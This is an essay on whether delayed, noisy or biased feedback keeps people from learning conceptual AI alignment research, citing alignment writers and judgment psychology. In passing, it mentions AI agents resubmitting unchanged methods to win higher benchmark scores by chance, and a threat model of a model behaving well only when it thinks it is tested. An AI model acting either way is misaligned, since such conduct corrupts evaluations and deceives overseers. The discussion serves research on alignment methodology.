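# Slow and ambiguous feedback as an obstacle to learning conceptual alignment research

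## What conceptual alignment research is and what counts as feedback on it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems, including future ones far more capable than today's, pursue the aims people intend. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control as examples of the catastrophes that the company's alignment researchers want to prevent. Much of the field's work consists of experiments on existing AI models.

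Conceptual alignment research addresses alignment questions that experiments can't answer, often because nobody has yet built the systems they concern. Researchers describe how a future system might go wrong (a threat model), work out what a word like "agency" should mean, or propose a strategy for supervising machines smarter than their supervisors. Learners seldom find out quickly or clearly whether their ideas were right, and many people conclude that practice teaches the skill poorly. Assessing that conclusion requires knowing which work counts as conceptual and what counts as feedback.

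### Where the line runs

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Adam Shimi (adamShimi, 2021) divided the field in two. Conceptual research consists of "deconfusion", which means replacing a muddled notion with a clear one, and the search for solutions to the problems that clearer notions reveal. His examples included work on deception, abstraction and power-seeking. Applied research tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields like deep learning to alignment questions. He complained that colleagues kept telling him alignment papers were getting into the big machine learning conferences, when this was true only of applied papers. He added that universities taught the skills for applied work, while conceptual research depended on the few newcomers who had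 "bashed their heads long enough against the Alignment Forum".

Commenters questioned where adamShimi drew the line between conceptual and applied research. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for theoretical work, asked where software experiments outside mainstream machine learning belonged. adamShimi answered that he was classifying research, not researchers, so the experiments were applied and the rest of the project was conceptual. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wondered whether "conceptual" just meant talking openly about superintelligence. adamShimi granted that the two groupings look similar but thought the difference in methods also mattered. Of Byrnes's own posts, he classed the one on how the human brain acquires values as applied because it adapts neuroscience, and the one on safety in predictive learning as conceptual,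 although it discusses existing algorithms at length.

"Method" is still ambiguous, since it covers both how people come up with an idea and how they check it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research only by how people check it. He distinguishes three kinds of domain, based on the questions an evaluator can ask.

In a "number go up" domain, the evaluator checks whether a crisp metric improved. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did alignment research of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce deception, sycophancy and eight other faults in small language models, and scored every method on public benchmarks.

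In "normal science", the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or what an interpretation of its results predicts. Scientists still have a good record of agreeing on the answers, which Carlsmith attributes to constant contact with experiment and to the formal methods of mathematics and logic. One of his examples from alignment is a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models became notably misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. A sceptic can test this by repeating the training with different code and checking whether the models still become misaligned.

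In conceptual research, evaluators have neither resource and must rely on thinking and arguing, with no answer to look up afterwards. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he thinks humanity has a weak record of judging such work. One of his examples from alignment is the 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of "learned optimization", the worry that training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal its trainers did not intend.

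Einstein's theory of relativity does not count as conceptual research on this definition. Although it took about as much conceptual thinking as any piece of science ever has, physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions, so they did not have to settle the matter by argument alone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter thought this undersold how far ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two figures for how long certain signalling molecules in the brain take to be reabsorbed, one near 1 millisecond and the other near 10. Repeating both experiments would only reproduce both numbers. Resolving the conflict takes the idea that one team was not measuring what it believed it was. Carlsmith agreed that science is full of such ideas, but replied that experimenters can plausibly test this one once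 somebody has thought of it.

Another commenter would have replaced the three domains with a single scale from easy to verify to hard to verify. Carlsmith agreed that the scale is what ultimately matters but wanted to keep in view what makes verification easy. His classification of borderline cases fits the scale rather well. He writes in a footnote that a provable theorem about AI systems is not conceptual research, but that choosing the definitions that make the theorem relevant to alignment is closer to it, because no proof can establish that a definition captures the intended idea. He counts Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal of "debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, as conceptual, but he would have called it empirical had they proposed it when they could test it immediately.

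Conceptual alignment research is alignment work that people must judge mainly by thinking and arguing, because neither experiment nor formal proof settles it when it needs judging. Empirical alignment research, roughly what Shimi calls applied, makes claims that researchers can test with experiments on AI systems. A single project may well contain both.

### Verdicts, and what can be wrong with them

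A verdict is any signal a learner can use to tell whether an idea was good, such as a benchmark score, a gap in a proof, a critic's objection, or an event that confirms a forecast ten years later. Some verdicts are more useful to a learner than others. Raemon (2023), in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, proposed training people to think better by designing better feedback for them, and a commenter on the post rated feedback by speed, noise and richness.

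Speed refers to the delay between having an idea and receiving a verdict on it, which is a second or two for an archer. Noise is random error in the verdicts. The commenter's example was high-frequency trading, where results come in fast but each one depends much more on luck than on skill. Richness is how much each verdict tells the learner. An evening's conversation tells someone far more than an unanswered message on a dating site, which carries almost no information. In research, the difference is often between hearing only that an answer was wrong (outcome feedback) and hearing why (explanatory feedback).

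The commenter's list lacks bias, meaning systematic error, which for conceptual work may be the worst defect. Some simple algebra separates it from noise. Let an idea have true quality *q*, and let each verdict on it be

*v* = *q* + *b* + *e*,

where *b* is the bias and *e* a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The average of *n* independent verdicts is then *q* + *b*, give or take about σ/√*n*. If critics score ideas out of ten with a random error of two points, sixteen of them bring the random part down to half a point. The bias stays exactly where it was, and would stay there after sixteen thousand. A learner can beat noise by patience. Against bias the only help is a different source of verdicts.

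In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to identify which research tasks are dangerous. "Crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while "fuzzy" tasks lack them. Fuzziness by itself does little harm. Nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though hardly anyone could specify the criteria. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which the paper calls hard to supervise. One of its historical examples is the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light must travel. A student who asked twenty physicists of the time about it would have heard the same mistake from all of them.

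### Three learners over one month

Three invented learners, with some details from real projects, show what this amounts to in practice.

An engineer wants to train a small language model to stop stating falsehoods under pressure, but the training script keeps producing a model no better than the old one. An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives an idea of how quickly feedback arrives in such work. Each method trained a model for about thirty minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then computed, for each benchmark, how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that did not raise the score on every benchmark scored zero overall. At eight runs a day, the engineer gets about 160 results in twenty working days, and they are fairly informative because the breakdown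 by benchmark shows where a method failed.

Benchmark scores are also noisy, and noise can turn into bias when a learner keeps only the best result. Chen and colleagues caution that their top score is the highest of roughly 150 and so overstates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scoring errors followed a bell curve, the top score would exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations on average. Some of the AI agents resubmitted unchanged methods to try for a higher score by chance. Testing the top method on a benchmark that played no part in the tuning removes this bias.

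By the end of the month the engineer knows which changes helped, roughly how much, and whether the gain holds up on fresh tests, but not whether the model would behave well once deployed. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, that is what alignment researchers really want to know, and they cannot safely find out by releasing a dangerous system and watching it. They use proxies instead, and deciding what a proxy implies is itself a fuzzy task. So even the engineer, who gets the most feedback of the three learners, gets none on the last step of the argument, from proxy results to behavior in deployment.

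The second learner is trying to prove that an agent of a certain mathematically defined kind will never resist being switched off. This learner gets feedback more slowly and less often than the first. An attempt may take a week to fail, but the counterexample usually shows what went wrong, and whether a step is valid depends little on luck or fashion. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step mechanically, can cut the delay to seconds, but only if someone has already translated the area's basic notions into its language. A doctoral student in mathematics who commented under Raemon's post tried this with the proof assistant Lean for about a week, got little further than one definition, and gave up. After a month, the learner might have several failed attempts and one sound lemma, and can be almost certain that the lemma follows from the definitions. But nobody has told the learner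 whether the definitions describe anything worth worrying about, and working that out is the conceptual part of the research.

In a twelve-page threat model, the third learner argues that an AI model could learn to behave well only when it has reason to think someone is testing it. The learner shares the draft in the second week and by the end of the fourth has received margin notes from a mentor and comments from four strangers on a forum.

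These verdicts are quick and informative. One reader might show that the argument uses "goal" in two senses, and another might point to an earlier paper with a better version of the third section. The verdicts may also be fairly reliable about craft. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even though they disagree about the big questions. A good mentor in alignment may likewise be able to tell a strong draft from a weak one.

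None of the five readers can tell the threat modeller whether a model would actually do this. Two find it plausible and one finds it far-fetched. Five opinions are too few to average away much noise, and if all five readers learned the subject from the same essays, averaging would not remove their shared errors. Praise is even harder to use, because an author can usually check a specific gap that a reviewer names, but cannot verify that nothing is missing when a reviewer finds no gaps. The commenter with the neurotransmitter example made this point about AI reviewers in the LessWrong thread, and it applies equally to human ones. The threat modeller therefore ends the month with some real corrections to the reasoning and the prose, but almost no evidence about whether the central claim is true.

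### Judging ideas and training people

People often confuse whether the field can judge an idea at all with whether a learner receives enough feedback, of good enough quality, to get better at having ideas. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. address the first question, because they want to know whether people could trust alignment research produced by AI systems.

Feedback can come soon enough for a field but too late for someone learning to do research in it. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and physics benefited whether or not any particular believer lived to learn from the correction. One decisive test settles an idea for the whole field, but a learner needs feedback on many ideas, while the reasoning behind each is still fresh enough to revise.

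A field can also settle very little while its members improve. Raemon, who builds forum software for a living, concedes in a post that the most respected alignment researchers disagree deeply, even about what counts as progress, but predicts that people can learn to think better in such a domain if they invent feedback for themselves. Raemon started with a book of physics puzzles, working on each until 95% confident, looking up the answer, and then asking what better thinking would have looked like. When the post was written, the trial had run for a couple of weeks, and Raemon said it was too early to tell whether it worked. One commenter doubted the whole approach for a science as young as alignment, arguing that a feedback loop needs a target and that finding the target is much of the difficulty in early science.

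The complaint that conceptual alignment research is hard to learn is about whether individual learners can improve. If a mentor's written comments, though possibly biased, reliably led a learner to produce better threat models, the complaint would be mistaken, even if the field took thirty years to find out which threats were real. The complaint could also be correct in a field that eventually settled every question, if the answers came too late to help the people who had asked them.

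## The argument that poor feedback blocks learning by practice

The case for thinking that practice teaches conceptual research poorly comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Practice improves a person's judgment of ideas only if it brings informative verdicts, meaning verdicts that come soon enough to use, are clear, and depend on whether the idea was sound.
2. Practice in conceptual alignment research brings few verdicts on whether ideas were right, and those few come late and stay in dispute.
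3. So practice alone improves conceptual judgment slowly or not at all.

The argument is about trying to improve by writing one threat model after another, not about learning from lectures, textbooks or a good supervisor.

The second premise is largely a matter of observation. Carlsmith notes that researchers still disagree about which existing alignment work is any good. He also writes that as AI systems have become more capable, researchers have become better able to test hypotheses from older theoretical discussions of deceptive AI. These results come years after the hypotheses were proposed. The first premise needs support from psychology because it is a claim about how people learn.

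### Two conditions for skilled judgment

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying people with excellent intuitions, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the resulting paper, gives two conditions that must both hold before a professional's intuition deserves trust.

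The first condition is that the environment has "high validity", meaning stable relationships between cues a person could notice and what happens next. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, but a share price probably gives none before it moves, since any public information that predicted the move would already be in the price. The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback.

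Either condition can fail while the other holds. Firefighters in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding may face warning signs that they have never had a chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasters, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task is impossible.

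Which condition is missing matters a great deal for conceptual alignment research. If it is only the second, someone could invent better feedback and learners would improve. But if questions about future AI systems are like questions about the history of the next century, there are no cues to learn and better feedback would not help. Which case applies probably varies with the question. A trained reader can find an ambiguous term in an argument because it is on the page. Predicting whether a training method will produce a deceptive model ten years from now may be more like the forecasts Tetlock studied.

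Learners can't tell by introspection whether their judgment is accurate. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly after each interview that he knew the person. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still had the feeling of insight after learning this. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. It often reflects how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality, so people tend to be overconfident when the evidence is flimsy and repetitive.

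They also describe "fractionated" expertise, which is real skill at some parts of a job and none at others. Financial analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term ones is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. The confidence they earn in short-term judgments carries over to long-term ones. Conceptual researchers seem vulnerable to the same overconfidence. Years of sound comments on craft could leave a researcher feeling expert at judging whether the threat is real.

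The article only partly supports the first premise, though, because it is about intuition, and much of research is slow and deliberate. Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as the recognition of familiar patterns. It does work together with deliberation. Klein's fire commanders usually thought of one plausible plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they saw it would fail. Similarly, a researcher has a hunch that an idea deserves a month's work and then spends the month looking for flaws in it. The two conditions apply fairly directly to the hunch but less well to the search for flaws, because people can learn explicit rules of reasoning without discovering them by trial and error. Kahneman and Amos Tversky once asked expert statisticians, including two textbook authors, to choose sample sizes by intuition. The experts chose badly, ignoring rules they knew, and Kahneman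 and Tversky recommended calculating the size instead. So the first premise is best supported as a claim about research taste.

### How many verdicts a learner needs

A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how slow this learning might be. Suppose a learner has two ways of working. Habit A, which might be starting from a concrete story of something going wrong, produces a sound idea 60% of the time. Habit B, which might be starting from an abstract definition, produces one 40% of the time. The learner doesn't know these rates and has to infer from verdicts on the ideas which habit is better. Few changes in working habits would make so large a difference, so this example makes the learner's task easier than it would usually be.

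Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two treatments. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains the usual standard. If the treatments are equally good, the test should have only a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction. If they do differ by the expected amount, it should have an 80% chance of detecting that (its "power"). When each result is simply favourable or unfavourable, Gan's general formula becomes

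*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *n* is the number of verdicts needed on each habit, and *a* and *b* are the shares of ideas from habits A and B that get a favourable verdict. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If verdicts are always right, *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.4, and *n* comes to about 94.

Now let the verdicts be fallible. Write *q* for the probability that a verdict is right (earlier the letter stood for an idea's quality). An idea gets a favourable verdict if it is sound and the judge is right, or if it is unsound and the judge is wrong. Therefore

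*a* = 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) and *b* = 0.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*),

and the gap that the learner can observe is

*a* − *b* = 0.2(2*q* − 1).

The gap is the full 0.2 when verdicts are perfect and shrinks to zero when they are no better than a coin toss (*q* = 0.5). Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, even a modest loss of accuracy substantially increases the amount of practice needed.

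| Accuracy of verdicts | Favourable, habit A | Favourable, habit B | Verdicts needed per habit | Time to test both habits at one idea a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 94 | 16 years |
| 80% | 56% | 44% | 268 | 45 years |
| 60% | 52% | 48% | 2,446 | 408 years |

An engineer who makes eight training runs a day could collect the 188 perfect verdicts in five weeks. Even in the worst row, the engineer would need only about two and a half years. The same loss of accuracy that delays the engineer prevents a threat modeller from learning the lesson.

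The table overstates the difficulty, because a learner can reasonably change a working habit before the evidence is statistically significant. Suppose a learner collects ten verdicts on each habit, adopts whichever did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. This learner picks habit A 81% of the time if the verdicts are perfect, 70% if they are 80% accurate, and 57% if they are 60% accurate. Practice with poor verdicts is therefore better than guessing, though only slightly at 60% accuracy.

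More readers also help, if their errors are independent. If five readers are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 68% of the time, which cuts the number of ideas needed per habit from 2,446 to about 730.

The most important qualification is that the calculation treats every verdict as a bare yes or no, the least informative kind of outcome feedback. A reader who points out that an argument uses "goal" in two senses gives the author something to check immediately and to watch for in every later draft. One such comment may change a habit more than many yes-or-no verdicts would. The calculation therefore makes the conclusion plausible for learners who hear only whether people thought they were right, but much less so for learners who also hear why. Experiments are needed to measure how much real learners benefit from either kind of feedback.

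### Why bias does more damage than noise

In that example the judges made mistakes at random, so a patient enough learner would still end up with the better habit. Suppose now that the judges like familiar ideas. Of ideas that are neither sound nor familiar they approve 30%. Soundness raises an idea's chance of approval by 20 percentage points, and familiarity raises it by 40. Habit A, the better one, produces ideas that look familiar 30% of the time, while habit B does so 80% of the time. The approval rates are then

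habit A: 30 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.3 × 40) = 54%

habit B: 30 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.8 × 40) = 70%.

These judges respond to soundness exactly as strongly as the 60%-accurate judges did, approving sound ideas 20 percentage points more often than unsound ones. But the learner sees the worse habit win approval 16 points more often, and by the same formula, about 140 verdicts per habit are enough to establish, to the medical standard, the wrong conclusion that this habit is better. Reaching the right conclusion with the 60%-accurate judges took 2,446 verdicts per habit.

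More practice makes things worse when the judges are biased. After a thousand verdicts on each habit, the learner with noisy judges prefers the better habit about 96% of the time, while the learner with biased judges almost never does. This second learner has learned to predict what these judges will like. Praise becomes more frequent, so the training appears to have worked, and the learner's confidence presumably rises.

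Kahneman and Klein call such settings "wicked" environments, a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. His best example is an early twentieth-century hospital physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then moved on to the next patient without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. His feedback was clear, but each case strengthened his false belief that he could sense typhoid early. A milder version could happen in research if a senior figure predicts that a topic will prove important, steers money and students into it, and later takes the resulting papers as confirmation.

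Nobody has measured how strongly readers of conceptual alignment work favour the familiar, so the example says nothing about how bad the problem is.

### Judging ideas by whether they hang together

Steven Byrnes would object that people can also judge ideas without outside feedback. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he distinguishes gathering new evidence from internal discernment, which is a sense of whether an idea is plausible and elegant, whether it contradicts itself, and whether it fits what people already know. He writes that if some mathematicians were locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, although no new data had reached them. People built all of modern mathematics this way, without software to check their proofs. Byrnes also claims, and this bears directly on the first premise, that discernment can improve over time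 "despite no ground truth", as it does in people who spend years thinking about mathematics.

In a forum exchange about whether alignment has any concrete feedback, one commenter wrote that people can tell whether ideas make sense if they think hard about them, so there is "plenty of feedback" at the level of abstract philosophy of mind, but it goes unused. The commenter also compared alignment with higher mathematics, where only a few people can see which statements are true and everyone else's confident opinions may add up to a false consensus.

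This argument has considerable merit, but people also miss feedback that is available to them. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents. Checking that answer takes seconds (the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20), yet Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities like MIT and Princeton got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Conceptual researchers very likely miss feedback in the same way, by not working through what their own claims imply.

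But the mathematicians in the building do get verdicts, from each other and from their own work on paper, whenever a step fails to follow or somebody finds a counterexample. The example adds to the possible sources of verdicts but doesn't refute the first premise. Byrnes also claims that years of thought improve discernment, but mathematicians who have spent years thinking may have better discernment because people with poor discernment give up sooner.

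Internal checks are also limited because a contradiction shows that something is wrong with an idea, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that the idea is right. The aether theory fitted most of what physicists knew for decades. Kahneman and Klein warn about the feeling that an idea is coherent, since people get it from coherent errors as readily as from coherent truths. The commenter may be right that a few people can see which alignment ideas are sound, but learners cannot tell by introspection whether they are among them.

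Byrnes imagines a cynic who replies that fields without ground truth, such as moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, are the very fields that have made no progress in fifty years. He grants the cynic "a kernel of truth" but calls the claim far too strong. In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, he came closer to the cynic's view. In biology, he wrote, people with good discernment work out the answer early and then gather evidence until everyone else concedes. Philosophers, in his account, can't settle arguments this way, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise and hire others like themselves. If alignment works like that, learners with poor discernment may have their mistakes confirmed by senior people whose discernment is also poor.

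This objection requires a change to the second premise. Learners in conceptual research can get much more feedback than they usually do on whether an idea is coherent, but they lack feedback on whether a coherent idea is true.

### Learning conceptual thinking in ordinary science

Learners could perhaps pick up the skill somewhere with better feedback. Carlsmith and the commenter who described two conflicting brain measurements agreed that ordinary science is full of conceptual thinking. Carlsmith thought experimenters could plausibly test the commenter's explanation of the conflict.

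This is encouraging for a learner, because people in a laboratory have conceptual thoughts and then find out whether those thoughts were right. Somebody who spent five years asking "is this experiment measuring what we think it is?" could get dozens of fairly trustworthy answers.

Two things limit the encouragement. First, the skill may not carry over to questions that no experiment can settle, and laboratory practice cannot show whether it does. Second, experiments test only the ideas people have, so ordinary science probably trains people to assess suspicions better than it trains them to have the right ones. A scientist who wrongly suspects a hidden assumption will find out, but one who never thinks of the assumption gets no feedback on it. The commenter imagined such a researcher, Emma, who accepts only what experiments can test and attributes the two conflicting figures to the messiness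 of biology. She might well publish the faulty figure, see others cite it, and count the episode as a success. The worst mistakes in conceptual work are often of this kind, because a threat model usually fails through a possibility its author never considered.

### When nobody knows the target

The commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* who objected that a young science has no known target gave Charles Darwin as an example. When Darwin boarded the Beagle, he assumed, like nearly every other naturalist, that species were separately created and permanent. It is hard to see what feedback could have led him to the idea that species change when he wasn't considering that possibility. The commenter thought that early science can mean staying confused for years, and that curiosity and obsession carry people through it. A demand for quick feedback, on this view, would push them to formalise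 too soon or to abandon the questions that confuse them.

Raemon answered that the post was about training people, and that nobody should choose research questions by how quickly they can be answered. Raemon added that people were already drifting towards machine learning experiments because the feedback there is clearer, and that without some way to practise open-ended thinking, the alternative was to pick a direction, explore it for months or years, and hope to have good taste.

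The Darwin example counts against any hope that enough verdicts would produce a great theorist, since a verdict can only judge an idea that somebody has already had. If feedback can't train skill at finding new questions, the first premise may be too narrow, but the conclusion that practice alone teaches little gets stronger, unless long confusion is itself a kind of practice that works. The commenter gave no evidence that it is, and many other obsessive naturalists may have stayed confused and been forgotten.

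Darwin got feedback of another sort. The commenter mentions that Darwin tried to predict what rock formations would look like before he reached them, and accepts that this may have sharpened his eye for differences that other people missed. Such predictions need no final target, and from a failed one the observer can learn that something is missing from their picture, though not what. Another participant in the discussion, who broadly shares the commenter's worry, raises Michael Faraday as a counterexample. Faraday relied on experiments he could check quickly, and he was also superb at finding the next question in a science that barely existed. Two examples prove little, but they make it hard to claim that frequent feedback is incompatible with asking original questions.

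### Whether strong researchers can be trained or only found

If practice doesn't produce good conceptual researchers, a research organisation might decide to stop training people and look for the few who already have the talent. Kahneman and Klein partly support this idea. "Talent surely matters," they write, and even in chess, where feedback is excellent, most dedicated players never become grandmasters. But they add that weaker players could recognise a brilliant move by Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov once somebody led them through it, which suggests that many people could learn to see why a move is good even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

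The premises concern only learning through repeated attempts, where the learner depends on whatever feedback the work provides. Someone who fails to improve that way might still improve with a teacher or better feedback. The premises therefore don't show that talent is fixed, because we would expect poor results from unaided practice whether ability is inborn or badly taught.

Searching for talent does not avoid the feedback problem, because selectors have to find out later whose ideas were right to learn which applicants have good conceptual judgment. Kahneman's officer assessments failed at selection despite having far better statistics than alignment has. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn from results and still gave too much weight to how a player looked. When the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which professions develop expertise, he put personnel selectors and college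 admissions officers among those whose experienced members perform poorly. If senior researchers favour familiar ideas, they will also tend to pick applicants who produce them.

Teaching can sometimes pass on a skill without each learner having to wait for the feedback it was built on. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were responding to. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A second study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, and its researchers turned them into a course for new staff. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but this is weaker evidence that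 it worked than a measured improvement in the new nurses' judgment would be. The method also depended on the blood tests, because without them nobody could have distinguished the skilled nurses from the merely confident ones. Teachers of conceptual research can use the same method for faults that someone has already learned to recognise reliably, such as a key word used in two senses. But they have no equivalent of the blood test for working out whom to interview about judging whether a threat is real.

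## Experiments and field studies on learning from delayed or unreliable feedback

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested versions of the first premise, that practice improves judgment only if it comes with informative feedback. Most of their experiments use small artificial tasks, so that the experimenter knows the right answers and can control how late or unreliable the feedback is. Comparisons between professions are less controlled but closer to real work.

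### Which professions learn from experience

When meteorologists in a 1977 study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Most people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are right about 70% of the time. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of research on experts, Larrick and Feiler (2015) put meteorologists among the few experts whose stated probabilities closely match events, along with experienced bridge players and horse bettors. Clinical psychologists and political pundits do only slightly better than novices.

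Feedback is part of the explanation. Hogarth contrasts wicked environments, where feedback is distorted, ambiguous or delayed, with kind ones, where it is clear and immediate. The feedback in ordinary jobs has milder defects than the typhoid physician's. A manager learns how the people she hired turned out, but not the people she rejected. A shopkeeper with unsold stock knows exactly how much he overestimated demand, but one who sells out knows only that customers wanted more. Feiler, Tong and Larrick found that people in the shopkeeper's position come to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in basic stock management and paid for accuracy.

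A researcher whose readers raise no objections to a threat model can't tell how much more scrutiny the draft would have survived, just as a shopkeeper who sells out can't tell how much more customers would have bought.

The other part of the explanation is how predictable the task is, which can depend on small changes in the question. Sports experts can estimate the likely margin of victory in a football game quite accurately, but they can't reliably say which team will beat that estimate, because it already reflects what everybody knows. Similarly, people can probably learn to predict which drafts senior researchers will like, but spotting an idea that all of them have underrated may be more like predicting which team will beat the estimate.

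To measure how much feedback itself matters, researchers have to control it, because comparing professions can't isolate its effect. Meteorologists get faster feedback than pundits, but they also make far more forecasts, about a more regular subject, and different people go into the job. Larrick and Feiler point out a related weakness in studies of how many hours it takes to become an expert. Researchers usually find the experts first and count their hours afterwards, and people without much ability have often given up by then.

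### Learning when verdicts are noisy

In the standard experiment, a person sees a few numbers (the cues), predicts another number from them, and then sees the true value. This repeats for dozens or hundreds of trials. The true value is the output of a formula plus random error, so even someone who knew the formula would miss by a little each time.

Klayman (1983), in *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, summed up thirty years of research by calling people "absolutely terrible" at learning in such environments. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, random error made up only 12% of the variation in the outcome, so perfect use of the cues would have produced a correlation of 0.94 between predictions and outcomes. After 200 trials with feedback, the average participant had reached 0.21. People in such experiments drop correct hypotheses because of an unlucky trial and return to ones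 they have already rejected. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who ran many of the experiments, concluded in 1980 that even "massive amounts of practice" do not lead people to the best strategies, because they lack a good way of thinking about chance. *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks* (Brehmer and Kuylenstierna, 1978) reports four experiments in which telling people that chance was involved did not solve this problem.

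This is not strong support for the first premise, because the rule participants had to learn was itself difficult. Hoffman's formula related each cue to the outcome through a sine curve, so a rise in the cue sometimes meant a rise in the outcome and sometimes a fall. Klayman also describes an experiment by Brehmer and Kuylenstierna with two cues, where a higher cue always pointed to a higher outcome. The best possible correlation was 0.80, so random error made up 36% of the variation, three times as much as in Hoffman's task. Participants still passed 0.70 within 60 trials. They learned more from much noisier feedback because the relationship between the cues and the outcome was simpler.

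A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, points the same way. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected almost 320,000 judgments from 78 papers, covering 259 different task environments (249 in the published *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008)). They used a standard decomposition of accuracy, which, apart from a small term for knowledge that a straight-line model misses, is

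achievement = matching × consistency × predictability.

Achievement is the correlation between a person's judgments and the true values. Matching measures how closely the person's cue weights resemble the correct ones. Consistency measures how steadily the person applies those weights across cases. Predictability is the highest correlation with the true values that a linear formula could reach. Matching, consistency and predictability averaged 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79. Their product is 0.51, close to the observed average achievement of 0.55.

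Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between predictability and the two human components, matching (−0.01) and consistency (0.08). Noise lowered the maximum possible achievement, but people came about as close to that maximum in noisy environments as in orderly ones. If questions about future AI systems had a predictability of 0.3, a judge with average matching and consistency would achieve about 0.19, and a perfect judge only 0.3. The average judge's score would look very poor, even though they had learned most of what there was to learn.

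That comparison is across experiments with different tasks, so it is weaker evidence than varying the noise within one task. Still, it is evidence against interpreting the first premise to mean that noisy verdicts teach nothing. The number of cues mattered more. Average matching was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. This is relevant because anyone deciding whether a threat model is plausible has to weigh many considerations.

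In these experiments, moreover, the experimenters had usually already chosen the cues. Klayman objected that outside the laboratory people have to discover what to pay attention to, and that leaving out an important factor does more harm than weighting it slightly wrong. To study this, he had twelve students spend about ten hours over seven days trying to predict where a moving point would stop on a screen full of geometric figures. The hidden rule combined six cues, but the students could directly see only two, the size and shape of a figure. They had to think of the others themselves, such as how close the point would pass to the figure.

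The students improved steadily for at least six days. Differences between days accounted for about 47% of the variance left after other factors (calculated from the reported statistics by the usual conversion), which is a large effect. Half the students wrote daily hints for an imagined newcomer, and these hints included more of the real cues as the days went on. Klayman's later *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, with 36 students in two studies, also concluded that people used outcome feedback to find cues they had not been told about.

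This is the most encouraging laboratory result for a self-taught researcher, because much of conceptual work consists of finding the consideration that everyone missed. But in half-hour sessions, Klayman's students could run as many tests of their own design as they liked and see each result immediately, and the system had no random element. Even so, some of them kept believing that the pattern drawn on a figure mattered, which it didn't. A threat modeller can vary an imagined scenario just as freely but gets no empirical feedback from doing so.

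### Hearing whether and hearing why

The calculation about habits A and B assumed that learners hear only yes or no. In most experiments comparing that kind of outcome feedback with explanation, explanation worked better. Adelman (1981) compared the two on tasks whose subject matter varied in how much it helped people guess how the task worked. When it gave no help, people who received explanations performed better than people who saw only outcomes, even when the outcomes were perfectly predictable, with no noise.

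Psychologists call the explanations in these studies cognitive feedback, which Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided into three kinds in a 1989 review. *Task information* tells learners how the cues relate to the outcome, *cognitive information* describes how the learners have been using the cues, and *functional validity information* describes how well their judgments fit the task. The review suggested that task information was responsible for the improvements.

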